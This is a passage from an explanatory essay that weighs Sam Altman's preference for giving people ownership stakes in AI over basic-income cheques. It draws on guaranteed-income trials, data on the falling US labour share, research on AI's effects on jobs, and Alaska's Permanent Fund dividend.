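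- In Compton, California, 695 households received about $500 a month for two years, and Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, compared them with 1,402 others. The recipients' other income fell moderately. So did their spending, which is hard to explain if they had more money.
- Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid 1,067 people $400 a month for nine months during the pandemic. Researchers found no significant effect on employment or hours, but nine months is a short time in which to leave a job or go back to college.

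Duration seems to matter, because the effects on work in the OpenResearch study grew over the first years. The choice of data also seems to matter, since surveys alone would have shown only about half the drop in employment. Cash could plausibly help some people work, and Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* gives the example of someone who can now repair a car or pay for childcare. But OpenResearch's recipients did not report fewer such obstacles, and Rhodes told NPR that some who bought cars then had to pay for repairs.

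The best estimate therefore seems to be that a payment of this size would slightly reduce how much Americans work. None of these trials found people leaving work in large numbers.

### What a trial like this cannot show

OpenResearch tested cash as a supplement to wages. Recipients got $12,000 a year on top of whatever their households earned, and households in the comparison group had an average income of $48,200. If AI eliminated all of a household's work, the same payment would replace only a quarter of that average. The trial offers almost no evidence about how people would live in that situation, or how they would feel about being out of work when most of their neighbours were too.

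The experiment also relied on a working job market. Recipients who quit could expect to find another job, and many started looking when the payments were close to ending. In an economy with too few jobs, it would matter much less that cash makes people slightly less likely to take one.

The experiment could not show how a universal payment would change prices, because its 1,000 recipients were too few and too scattered across two large regions to affect them. In a town with 100 flats and 100 tenants, one tenant who receives an extra $1,000 a month can outbid a neighbour for a better flat, and rents barely move. If all 100 tenants receive the money and nobody builds more flats, they bid up the rents, and part of the payment goes to landlords. Prices would rise less for goods that producers can easily supply more of, such as most food.

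A national programme would also affect wages. In the experiment, an employer who lost a recipient could hire someone else at the same pay. If 4 per cent of adults across the country stopped working, employers would have to offer more to fill their vacancies, and some people would return. Recipients' extra spending would also create demand for workers, unless taxes reduced other people's spending by as much. Some of these effects would counteract others, and Vivalt and colleagues say that working them out would need further research. Alaska pays nearly all its residents, but its dividend was only $1,606 in 2019.

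Donors paid for the experiment, so nobody's taxes rose. Paying $1,000 a month to 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year. Raising taxes to fund that would give taxpayers a reason to work more, because they'd have less money, but also a reason to work less, because they'd keep less of each extra dollar they earned. The experiment offers a hint only about the first effect. Participants who started above the poverty line cut their earnings more when they received cash than poorer ones did. If that pattern also holds in reverse and further up the income scale, taking money from richer people might add more work than giving it to poorer people removes. But higher tax rates, which nobody in the trial faced, could easily cancel that gain.

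Finally, participants knew the payments would end after three years. A permanent income might lead more people to leave work for good, and Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Ludden he worried it would deepen a long decline in employment among some groups. But temporary payments might reduce work more than permanent ones would, if people took time off while the payments lasted. Permanent payments might also encourage longer training or bolder business plans.

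### Do the results justify Altman's change?

Altman declined NPR's request to discuss the findings when the first papers came out in July 2024. He didn't mention them in his widely quoted remarks to Thompson, and his doubts on the All-In podcast predate them. There is no good evidence that the study changed his mind.

The results would have been a fair reason for some of Altman's change of view. In 2016 he had asked whether people free from the fear of going hungry might "accomplish far more and benefit society far more". Over three years, the recipients accomplished about as much as the comparison group by most of the researchers' measures. Economists surveyed by Vivalt and colleagues had predicted the effect on work fairly well, but they too had expected better wages and more education. Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder and long-standing supporter of guaranteed income, told Ludden he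 hoped people would conclude from such studies that it "will not work alone". Altman expressed much the same view in 2026, when he said that a fixed payment was useful but insufficient.

The results give less support to his preference for ownership. A share that paid $1,000 a month in dividends would give people the same cash, and they would probably work slightly less, as recipients did here. The most relevant finding is that recipients built up no wealth. Someone who wants poor households to own assets could reasonably conclude that monthly cash won't achieve this, and that households need an asset they can't immediately sell. But recipients had pressing uses for the money, including food, rent and time away from work, and an asset they couldn't sell would have helped with these only through its dividends.

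The payment shrank relative to household income, which illustrates Altman's complaint about fixed payments. When the study began, $12,000 a year equalled 40 per cent of the average participant's household income. By the later surveys it equalled only 25 per cent of a comparison household's income, because incomes had grown while the payment stayed fixed. Inflation, the recovery from the pandemic and the participants' youth contributed to that growth, and AI had little to do with it.

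The drop in employment was the study's least welcome result, but it should trouble Altman less than most people because he is worried about an economy that needs fewer workers. It would be a serious problem in an economy that needs more. His case against relying on cash depends instead on a forecast that income will shift from people who work to people who own assets.

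## Is income shifting from workers to owners of capital?

In the United States, income is shifting from workers to owners of capital. Workers' share of business income is the lowest since the official series began in 1947. But most of the fall since 2000 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers have found little sign that AI has yet moved much income from wages to profits. Altman's premise therefore combines an observed trend with a forecast that AI will take it much further.

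### How statisticians measure it

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. The main American measure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP. Statisticians divide the total of wages, salaries, benefits and employers' payroll taxes by the value of what those businesses produce. The rest of that value is profits, interest, rent, some taxes and the wear on equipment.

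The self-employed make this measure less exact, because nobody records how much of their income comes from their work and how much from what they own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. Suppose a plumber works 2,000 hours a year and makes $70,000, in a sector where employees earn $40 an hour. The bureau would count $80,000 as income from labour and a loss of $10,000 as income from capital.

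Depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose as they age, matters more for AI. The official labour share divides pay by output before subtracting depreciation. If a firm produces $100 of output, pays $53 in wages and spends $17 replacing worn-out equipment, its official labour share is 53 per cent. But only $83 is left as income for workers and owners, and workers get 64 per cent of that. AI servers go out of date within a few years, so a data-centre boom can lower the official labour share even if the owners end up no richer.

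Housing also complicates measures of labor's share of income. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves, and count that imaginary rent as income from capital. A measure that includes it can fall because housing has become more expensive, even if employers divide their income the same way as before. The bureau's measure excludes owner-occupied housing.

These choices help explain why a second official measure is lower. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure counts none of what self-employed people earn as pay, and its total includes the imaginary rent.

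### The fall since 2000

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labour share at 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites an older bureau article that put it at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. The bureau has revised its data since that article, so the drop of 11 points is approximate. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so most of the fall happened years before generative AI.

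Economists have several explanations for the shift and still disagree about how much each one mattered. Machines and software took over routine work in factories and offices. Manufacturers moved production abroad or lost sales to imports, especially from China. Unions shrank, which weakened workers' bargaining position. Very large firms that need few employees for each dollar of sales took business from smaller ones. Statisticians also began to count software and research as investment, which raised the measured income of capital.

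Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. He attributed the gains to a decade of ordinary automation, to capital spending and to employers cutting back on hiring after the pandemic. He expects workers’ share of income to keep falling if the gains stay concentrated in a few firms.

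The labour share fell from 53.7 to 52.7 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2026, and rising prices explain this better than AI does. The share falls whenever businesses' prices rise faster than their labour costs per unit of output. In the second quarter, by the bureau's first estimate, prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0 per cent and unit labour costs at 1.3 per cent. That difference of 5.7 per cent a year is about 1.4 per cent a quarter, and reducing 53.7 by 1.4 per cent gives 52.9, the figure the bureau first published. Roytburg attributes inflation in those months to oil, so some of the drop may reverse.

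In the year to the third quarter of 2026, workers' hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. Owners did much better, as profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 per cent. Total corporate profits grew by $206 billion in the third quarter after growing by $384 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

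If AI were causing this, productivity should be rising unusually fast. It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but barely above the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Productivity grew much faster in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but quarterly figures vary widely.

### How AI could lower the share, or leave it unchanged

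Imagine an insurance office that employs ten clerks at $60,000 each and sells $1 million of services a year. The clerks get 60 per cent of the income, and the owners get the other $400,000. Then the office buys an AI system that does the work of four clerks and costs almost nothing to run.

| | Sales | Wages | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | 60% |
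| AI replaces four clerks and the office keeps the savings | $1,000,000 | $360,000 | $640,000 | 36% |
| Rival offices do the same, and competition lowers prices by the full saving | $760,000 | $360,000 | $400,000 | 47% |
| Customers spend the $240,000 they save on new work done by the four clerks | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | 60% |

The second row holds only if the office can keep its prices up. In the third row it can't, so customers get the gain and the owners are no better off than before. The labour share is still lower, because labour has become a smaller part of the cost of insurance. The share recovers only if people find new tasks that customers will pay for, such as advising homeowners on how to avoid floods, and nearly all of that money goes to wages.

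People might also buy more insurance at the lower price. The office would need to sell two-thirds more to employ all ten clerks again, but even then the labour share would stay at 47 per cent.

If the AI system's developer charged $200,000 a year for it, most of the saving would go to the developer, its data centres and their shareholders. Competition between AI developers therefore matters as much as competition between their customers.

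Whether AI lowers labour's share of income depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between labour and machines when relative prices change. Suppose AI becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to workers. If firms respond by using 20 per cent more AI per worker, their spending on AI rises relative to wages, and the labour share falls. If they use only 5 per cent more, their relative spending on AI falls, and the labour share rises. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves that, in a model economy, an expansion of AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above one, raises it if the elasticity is below one, and leaves it unchanged at exactly one. With the model's standard settings, 10 per cent more AI capital lowers the labour share from 53 to about 52.5 per cent, though wages still rise. Those settings are assumptions,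 and nobody knows the true elasticity for AI systems that keep improving.

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income, so wages can rise while that share falls. If automation raises output per worker by 10 per cent and cuts the labour share from 60 to 57 per cent, the average wage rises by 4.5 per cent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is the usual case. They estimate that in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay. They calculate that the falling share accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

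Their result is the best reason not to treat a falling labour share as a disaster in itself. However, it assumes a competitive economy and describes the average wage, which can rise without helping a bookkeeper who loses a job. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models different kinds of workers separately and finds that wages fall for those AI can replace and rise for those whose work it complements. And if output grows faster than wages, the owners of capital pull further ahead even when everyone's pay goes up. Altman's wish for everyone to participate in the upside is about that gap.

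### What has happened to jobs and wages so far

The broadest evidence suggests that AI has had little effect on employment. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation should have left fewer people working in the most vulnerable occupations, but Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports broad stability. More than a year later, in November 2026, American employers cut 6,000 jobs, but unemployment was only 4.0 per cent, according to *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low* (Prior, 2026).

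Young workers may be an exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with. By June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations had fallen 19 per cent behind that of people their age in other occupations. Older workers' employment in exposed jobs such as customer service stayed fairly stable or grew, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

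Other researchers have found the same pattern with different data. Tucker used American employment records by industry and state, and found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in exposed industries had fallen by 12.4 per cent relative to others by mid-2025. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared junior and senior staff at firms that had adopted AI. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), junior employment fell relative to senior employment, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors rather than because more of them left.

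It is much less clear that AI caused the decline. In Meng and Chen (2026), *How Much Labour Displacement*, two researchers at New York University collect several reasons for doubt:

- The gap in the ADP data shrinks once researchers take education into account, and part of it predates generative AI.
- Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in exposed industries to monetary policy, though the ADP researchers found no sign that exposed occupations are especially sensitive to interest rates.
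- In Denmark, early-career employment also fell, but the fall was not concentrated in workplaces that encourage employees to use AI.
- Young workers in exposed jobs suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before employers could replace them with a chatbot.

Changes in job advertisements are also hard to attribute to AI. Iscenko and Millet found that postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of that November. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29 per cent in September, down from 40 per cent in July. Because the gap narrowed so quickly, it probably reflects more than AI.

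Some researchers have even found that employment held up better in exposed work. Johnston and Makridis, whom the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites, found in American data up to 2024 that employment grew more in exposed sectors. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. They used a government household survey, which is public but much smaller than the ADP records, so it provides little information about narrow age groups.

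A survey may also find no effect because it is too small to detect one. Meng and Chen tested this by repeating the Budget Lab's comparison up to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations had grown by about 1.3 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 5.0 per cent to a rise of 7.6 per cent. They estimated that if employers had converted every hour AI saved into job cuts, the fall would have been roughly 4.6 per cent, just inside that margin. The data therefore can't rule out even this worst case for the amount of AI people were using.

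Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them only 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their time. If employers had cut their wage bills by the same percentage and kept all the money, the labour share would be about one percentage point lower, roughly a tenth of its fall since 2000. This is a rough upper limit, and it leaves out work that AI does without an employee, such as answering customers' messages overnight.

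There is less evidence on pay. Studies of freelance websites have generally found that generative AI lowered demand or earnings for work it does well, such as writing and translation. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) compares wage changes in parts of the city's labour market that were more and less exposed to the technology. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with wages about 17.5 per cent lower in 2023. By 2024 the estimated gap was about 10 per cent and no longer statistically significant. The 2023 estimate is hard to believe for the technology's first full year, and something else may have lowered the same workers' wages.

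AI's effect on profits is even harder to isolate. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in large firms. AI developers' revenue is still too small to have changed national income much. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to Prior. Even if all of that had come out of American wages, it would amount to less than 0.2 per cent of GDP. Companies that use AI could be saving far more than they pay for it, but if so, the savings should show up in employment data as researchers gather more of it.

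### Altman's forecasts about work

Altman's argument is about the future. In his March 2026 remarks on labour and capital, he also predicted that companies would very soon trust AI agents with tasks lasting days or weeks. Lichtenberg reports that he thought the cognitive capacity inside data centres might exceed all human capacity outside them by late 2028. He did not use these predictions to forecast wages or the labour share. He also doubted some of the evidence that seemed to support him, and accused some companies of "AI washing" their layoffs.

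Altman has been gloomier about the next few years than about the long run. He warned of "a painful adjustment" and of uncomfortable debates about how to reshape society. But in December 2025 he had said that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer", because he expected people to invent new roles. If he is right, the economy in the insurance example would spend years in the second or third row before reaching the fourth.

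By June 2026, others were describing Altman as more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, wrote that Altman and Amodei had withdrawn their predictions of a jobs apocalypse while preparing to sell shares in their companies to the public. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former chief adviser on AI, said that the two had "begun to walk back their claims of massive job loss". Neither Ma nor Sacks quoted Altman. Six months earlier, Altman had already denied being a long-term pessimist, so the change may have been mostly one of emphasis. The share sales would give him a reason to sound reassuring, but they don't show that he was insincere.

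Altman's prediction about prices causes more trouble for his argument. In the same March appearance he said OpenAI wanted to make AI "too cheap to meter", and imagined prices falling so far that measured GDP might plummet. If AI becomes that cheap, the companies that sell it will earn little on each unit, and most of the benefit will go to customers. For income to move to the owners of AI on the scale he fears, AI has to be good enough to replace workers. It also has to be scarce enough to command a high price, or its owners must own something else that stays scarce, such as land, energy or a dominant market position.

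Altman could be right about the balance between labour and capital even without mass unemployment. The labour share has fallen by about 11 points since 2000, yet most Americans who want a job still have one. If AI continues that trend by raising output faster than pay, the case for giving people a stake holds even without mass job losses.

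## Does owning a share do anything that a cheque cannot?

As a source of income, a share does nothing that a well-designed cheque cannot. A government can tie a cash payment to the income from capital, so that the payment rises as dividends would. But ownership can give people a vote, a lump sum and some legal protection against a hostile legislature. They get most of this only if they hold shares in their own names and can sell them, and some will then sell too cheaply.

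### The argument, step by step

Altman has not set out his argument in full, but his remarks to Thompson and Von fit together like this:

1. Capital's part of national income will grow as AI replaces labour.
2. A fixed payment will not grow with it.
3. A share in the capital will.
4. People want agency, a say in where things go, as well as money.
5. Ownership therefore serves people better than a cheque.

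The claim about capital's share of income is partly a forecast, though the American labour share has already fallen a long way. Suppose the claim is right, and that an economy has a total income of 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. If AI doubles total income to 200 but wages stay at 60, capital income rises to 140.

| Payment to the public | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
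| A fixed payment of 10 | 10 (10% of income) | 10 (5%) |
| A payment of 10 per cent of total income | 10 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Dividends from owning a quarter of all capital | 10 (10%) | 35 (17.5%) |
| A UBI from a 25 per cent tax on capital income | 10 (10%) | 35 (17.5%) |

Altman is right that the fixed payment falls behind and that the shares keep up. But the tax-funded UBI pays exactly as much as the shares, and private owners keep 105 in both cases. The public gains because its payment depends on capital income, and a government can arrange that with a tax as easily as with a stake.

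The growth in capital's share of income still matters because it determines which income the payment should be linked to. If capital had kept 40 per cent of the larger economy, it would have earned 80, and a quarter of that is 20, the same as the payment linked to total income. Capital's growing share of income is therefore a good reason to pay people out of capital income, but not to make them owners.

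A quarter of capital income would also not restore workers' old share of the total. Counting wages and the payment, workers receive 70 out of 100 before AI and 95 out of 200 afterwards. To keep 70 per cent of the total, they would need 80 from capital, or 57 per cent of capital income.

The example leaves out some differences between real taxes and real shares. If somebody founds a more successful company in 2030, a tax on capital income would cover it, but shares in today's companies would give their holders no part of it. Shares also produce cash only when a company pays dividends. Altman told the Washington infrastructure conference in March that OpenAI spends "a ton of money on infrastructure in advance of revenue", according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. Such a company may pay its shareholders nothing for years.

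Shares have two other advantages. Britain can't tax most of what an American AI company earns in America, but a British public fund could buy the company's shares. A single transfer of shares also discourages investment less than a yearly tax does, provided investors believe the government won't demand more shares later.

### What ownership can add

The rest of Altman's argument depends on agency, and shareholders have a say mainly through their votes. If OpenAI split a quarter of its voting shares equally among America's 250 million adults, each would hold one billionth of the votes. A public fund that voted the whole quarter as a block would have real power, but its managers would be the ones using it. Citizens could influence those managers only through elections, which is also how they can influence a tax.

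Altman may have meant a feeling of taking part rather than actual control. If so, he has offered no evidence that a $1,000 dividend feels different from a $1,000 cheque. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also wants people to have "meaning, purpose, and agency", and considers this more important than providing for them financially. But he thinks society as a whole has to work out how to achieve this. In his view, policy can't address it directly, but can give society more time by slowing job losses and supporting the people affected.

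The right to sell has a more definite value. If a share pays $1,000 a year, a buyer who wants a 5 per cent return will pay $20,000 for it. The owner could put the money towards a flat or a business, or might keep the share and borrow against it. A bank would be unwise to lend $20,000 against a cheque that the next Congress could abolish.

A government that wants people to have $20,000 can give them the money, and anyone who prefers shares can buy some. Shares do more than this only in special cases. A company short of cash might be able to hand over stock when it couldn't pay a tax. Or people who would spend a lump sum might keep a share, out of habit or because selling takes effort.

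A share in a person's own name is also safer from repeal than a promise of future cheques. The American constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property, whereas Congress can cut most benefits by passing a law. Congress could still raise the tax on dividends, however, and the protection does little for people who don't have shares yet. For example, the federal government now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, but children born later will get nothing unless Congress extends the programme.

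Finally, a share can work as insurance. Consider a translator who earns $50,000 a year but would earn only $20,000 if AI took over most of the work. Suppose an AI share would pay $15,000 a year in that case and $2,000 if the technology disappointed. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the share pays $8,500 on average.

| Translator's yearly income | AI succeeds | AI disappoints | Difference |
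|---|---|---|---|
| Wage alone | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Wage and a fixed cheque of $8,500 | $28,500 | $58,500 | $30,000 |
| Wage and the AI share | $35,000 | $52,000 | $17,000 |

The share and the fixed cheque cost the same on average, but the share pays more when AI succeeds, which is when the translator needs the money. This is probably the best economic argument for giving workers a stake in AI rather than in companies generally. At present, only people with savings can buy such insurance on the stock market. But a UBI funded by a tax on AI profits would insure the translator just as well, because it too would pay more when AI succeeded.

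### What ownership puts at risk

A household that depends on a share has to bear the share's losses. A government that depends on a tax also collects less in a bad year, but it can borrow to keep its payments steady. Few poor households can borrow cheaply in a recession.

People in difficulty may also sell too early. A family facing eviction might accept $12,000 for the share worth $20,000, giving up $1,000 a year for good in return for the equivalent of 12 years' payments. Many people probably would sell, since OpenResearch's recipients built up no wealth from their payments. The buyers would mostly be people who already own shares. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth of Americans hold 93 per cent of all equities. A free market in citizens' shares could take the country back towards that distribution within a few years.

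A government can ban people from selling their shares, as Altman's 2021 plan did for future payments from his fund. But the ban also stops them from raising a lump sum or borrowing against the shares. If their votes don't influence anything either, the shares give them only a right to a payment that varies from year to year, which a cheque could also provide.

AI companies may also earn too little for their shares to pay much if intelligence becomes a cheap utility, "like electricity or water", as Altman expects. He told the March conference that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in roughly 16 months. He also expected the scientific principles behind AI to become common knowledge that would "fit on a T-shirt". If every competitor knows those principles, none can charge much more than its costs.

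Altman expected companies to differ mainly in how much infrastructure they owned. If the profits went to the owners of that infrastructure, shares in AI developers would not give people a claim on them. A tax on all capital income, or a fund that owned a bit of everything, would collect money wherever the profits arose.

If competition held capital income in the example to 80 instead of 140, a quarter of it would pay 20 rather than 35. Most people would need the money less, because the other 60 would reach them as higher wages or lower prices. The translator might still be in trouble, because AI would be very cheap but they would have no clients and the same rent to pay.

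### Alaska's fund

Alaskans have owned an investment fund collectively for 50 years, and nearly all of them receive an equal cash payment from it. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) traces the fund to the 1970s, when state legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million and voters wanted to save some of the money still to come. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund.

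The money now moves through the fund in five steps, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026):

1. The state puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and similar income into the fund's principal, which legislators may not spend.
2. The corporation invests the money around the world. Its target is 32 per cent in listed shares, 20 per cent in bonds and similar assets, and the rest mainly in private companies and property.
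3. Realised investment gains go into a separate earnings account, which legislators may spend.
4. Each year the legislature can draw up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five past years. For the year to June 2027 that average was $79.9 billion, which allowed a draw of $4.0 billion.
5. The legislature divides the draw between public services and the dividend.

The first deposit into the Alaska Permanent Fund was $734,000. By 30 June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Over the previous year it had returned 12.4 per cent and received only $535 million in new royalties.

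Averaging over five years protects the budget from market swings. Between 2021 and 2022, the value used to calculate the draw fell from $81.5 billion to $75.9 billion, or about 7 per cent, but this reduced the average by far less. A fund that held shares in only a few AI companies could lose much more in a year, and would need a longer averaging period or a lower payout rate.

The draw also limits the fund's growth. The corporation aims to earn 5 per cent a year above inflation. If it succeeds and the legislature draws 5 per cent, the fund roughly keeps its real value, and any real growth comes mainly from royalties. Altman likes ownership because wealth compounds, but money the fund pays out no longer compounds there.

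Alaska pays the dividend to adults and children who have lived in the state for at least a year. Permanent residents and refugees qualify, but some people are excluded, such as those who spent the previous year in prison for a felony. Recipients have no stake in the fund that they could sell, don't vote its shares, and lose the dividend if they leave the state for good. The payment comes close to meeting the definition of a basic income, though it is far too small to live on. The programme therefore combines the collective ownership Altman prefers with a version of the policy he now doubts.

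### Did the dividend stop Alaskans working?

The dividend provides evidence that the OpenResearch experiment could not, because it is permanent and covers a whole economy. But nearly everyone in Alaska receives it, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Jones and Marinescu built one from a weighted average of other states, chosen to resemble Alaska before the payments started in 1982, and compared the two in later years. To see whether chance could explain the differences, they repeated the procedure for every other state and for false starting dates.

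They found no effect on employment. Their main estimate is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The share of Alaskans in part-time work rose by 1.8 points, or 17 per cent. Some people may have cut their hours, and others may have taken a part-time job after not working at all, but the data can't separate the two.

Jones and Marinescu think recipients' spending created enough jobs to offset the ones people gave up. Earlier evidence from lottery winners suggests that the extra income alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Earlier research on local spending suggests that the money should also have raised it by about 1.0 point, leaving a net fall of 0.7. The actual result was slightly better. It also differed between industries as their explanation predicts. Businesses that serve local customers, and so gain most from local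 spending, showed almost no effect, while those that sell to other places showed signs that people were working less.

This is good evidence that a small universal payment doesn't drive people out of work, but weaker evidence about a large one. The average family received about $3,900 a year, compared with $12,000 for a single recipient in the OpenResearch experiment. The money also came from oil and investments, so Alaska did not have to tax its residents to pay for it, whereas a national UBI would probably require taxes. Feinberg and Kuehn, whom Jones and Marinescu cite, compared Alaskans with one another and found that larger dividends reduced the hours people worked, but their method can't detect jobs created across the whole state.

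In a 2017 survey, 55 per cent of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on work incentives, 21 per cent said it had a positive effect and 16 per cent a negative one. Asked about their lives in general, 40 per cent said it had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference over five years.

None of these findings depends on ownership. An annual cheque of the same size from any other outside source would presumably have had the same effect on work.

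### Who decides the payout?

For more than three decades, a formula based on the fund's recent earnings set the dividend. In 2016, during a budget crisis, the governor vetoed about half of the money. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature dedicate the fund's income to dividends without approving them every year. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in 2017, ruling that the dividend has to go through the ordinary budget process and that the governor can veto it (summarised in Justia's *Wielechowski v. Alaska*).

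Legislators have fought over it ever since. An early draft of the 2026 budget contained a dividend of $0 as a placeholder. The Juneau Independent reported that a House committee then voted 6–5 for the full amount under the old formula, more than $3,650 each, though its leaders called that as implausible as zero. Paying it would have required nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account. KMXT (2026), a public radio station, reported that three Republicans from the minority joined the majority to remove the full dividend. The final payment was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The state could afford the extra $200 because the Iran war had raised oil prices.

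The sum for the full dividend implies about 650,000 recipients. The fund is therefore worth about $141,000 per recipient, and the $4.0 billion draw would come to about $6,150 each if the legislature paid it all out. The regular $1,000 dividend uses about a sixth of the draw. Two years earlier, the regular dividend used a quarter, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024).

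Alaska's fund, which Alaskans own collectively, grew from $65.1 billion in September 2020 to $91.9 billion in June 2026. Yet the Juneau Independent (2026) noted that the $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the lowest ever after inflation. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which the Juneau Empire put at about $3,300 in 2025 money. Altman's argument assumes that a stake pays people more as the asset grows, but a public fund does so only if someone is required to pass on the gains.

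The rest of the draw pays for schools, health care and other services, and helps Alaska do without a state income tax. But poorer families lose a larger share of their income when the dividend is cut. A cut of $1,000 a person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 per cent of an income of $40,000 and 1 per cent of an income of $400,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would fall more heavily on the richer family.

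Alaska's constitution has protected the fund's principal for 50 years, but it has never guaranteed the dividend. The governor has proposed an amendment, the Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23* (2026), that would require a dividend and cap withdrawals at 5 per cent of the fund's average value. It has been with the Senate's finance committee since January.

Even so, Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, which few cash programmes can match. The fund may have helped, because residents can see that the money exists and politicians find it risky to pay nothing. The Juneau Independent reports that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. This suggests that voters protect the payment better than legal ownership of the fund does, and they could protect a tax-funded cheque in the same way.

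### The replies of those who still favour cash

Basic income advocates can accept Altman's complaint about fixed payments without giving up the policy. Knight, writing for the Basic Income Earth Network, quotes the former US labour secretary Robert Reich on several ways to share the gains from AI: a fund could own half of all AI shares and pay everyone a yearly dividend, high taxes on the profits of the largest companies could pay for a UBI, or wealth taxes could pay for childcare and health care. Reich says the real question is where the political will would come from. The example of the 25 per cent tax supports this way of thinking, since the public's income depends much more on how much of capital's earnings it can claim than on the legal form of the claim.

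Cash is also faster. A government could start sending cheques within months of a wave of job losses, if it had the money, but a new fund would need years to build up before it paid much. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, reports that Jason Stockwood, a British minister, has backed a UBI to cushion people who lose jobs to AI.

Amodei's support for cash is conditional. In his June 2026 essay, he first recommends better data on job losses and incentives to keep people in work, including wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. A UBI comes last, as a response to large and permanent job losses. He mentions "universal capital accounts" as another way to provide support, so he doesn't present cash and ownership as mutually exclusive. He expects fast growth to create the tax base for either.

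His company makes the order more explicit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different measures for different levels of unemployment:

- **About 5 per cent:** open existing capital accounts to more people and let them hold stakes in AI companies, where the rules now allow only index funds.
- **About 10 per cent:** expand unemployment insurance, and add support for the worst-affected industries and help with basic needs.
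- **Unprecedented levels:** replace income for a large part of the workforce, possibly through a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or equity-sharing.

This order makes practical sense because capital accounts take a long time to grow. An account that starts with $1,000 and receives nothing more would hold about $4,600 after 18 years if it earned 8.8 per cent a year, the Alaska fund's average return over 42 years. That would help a young adult a little but do nothing for a 45-year-old who loses a job next year. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has an interest in how governments tax and regulate AI, and it admits it is less certain about the measures for extreme unemployment.

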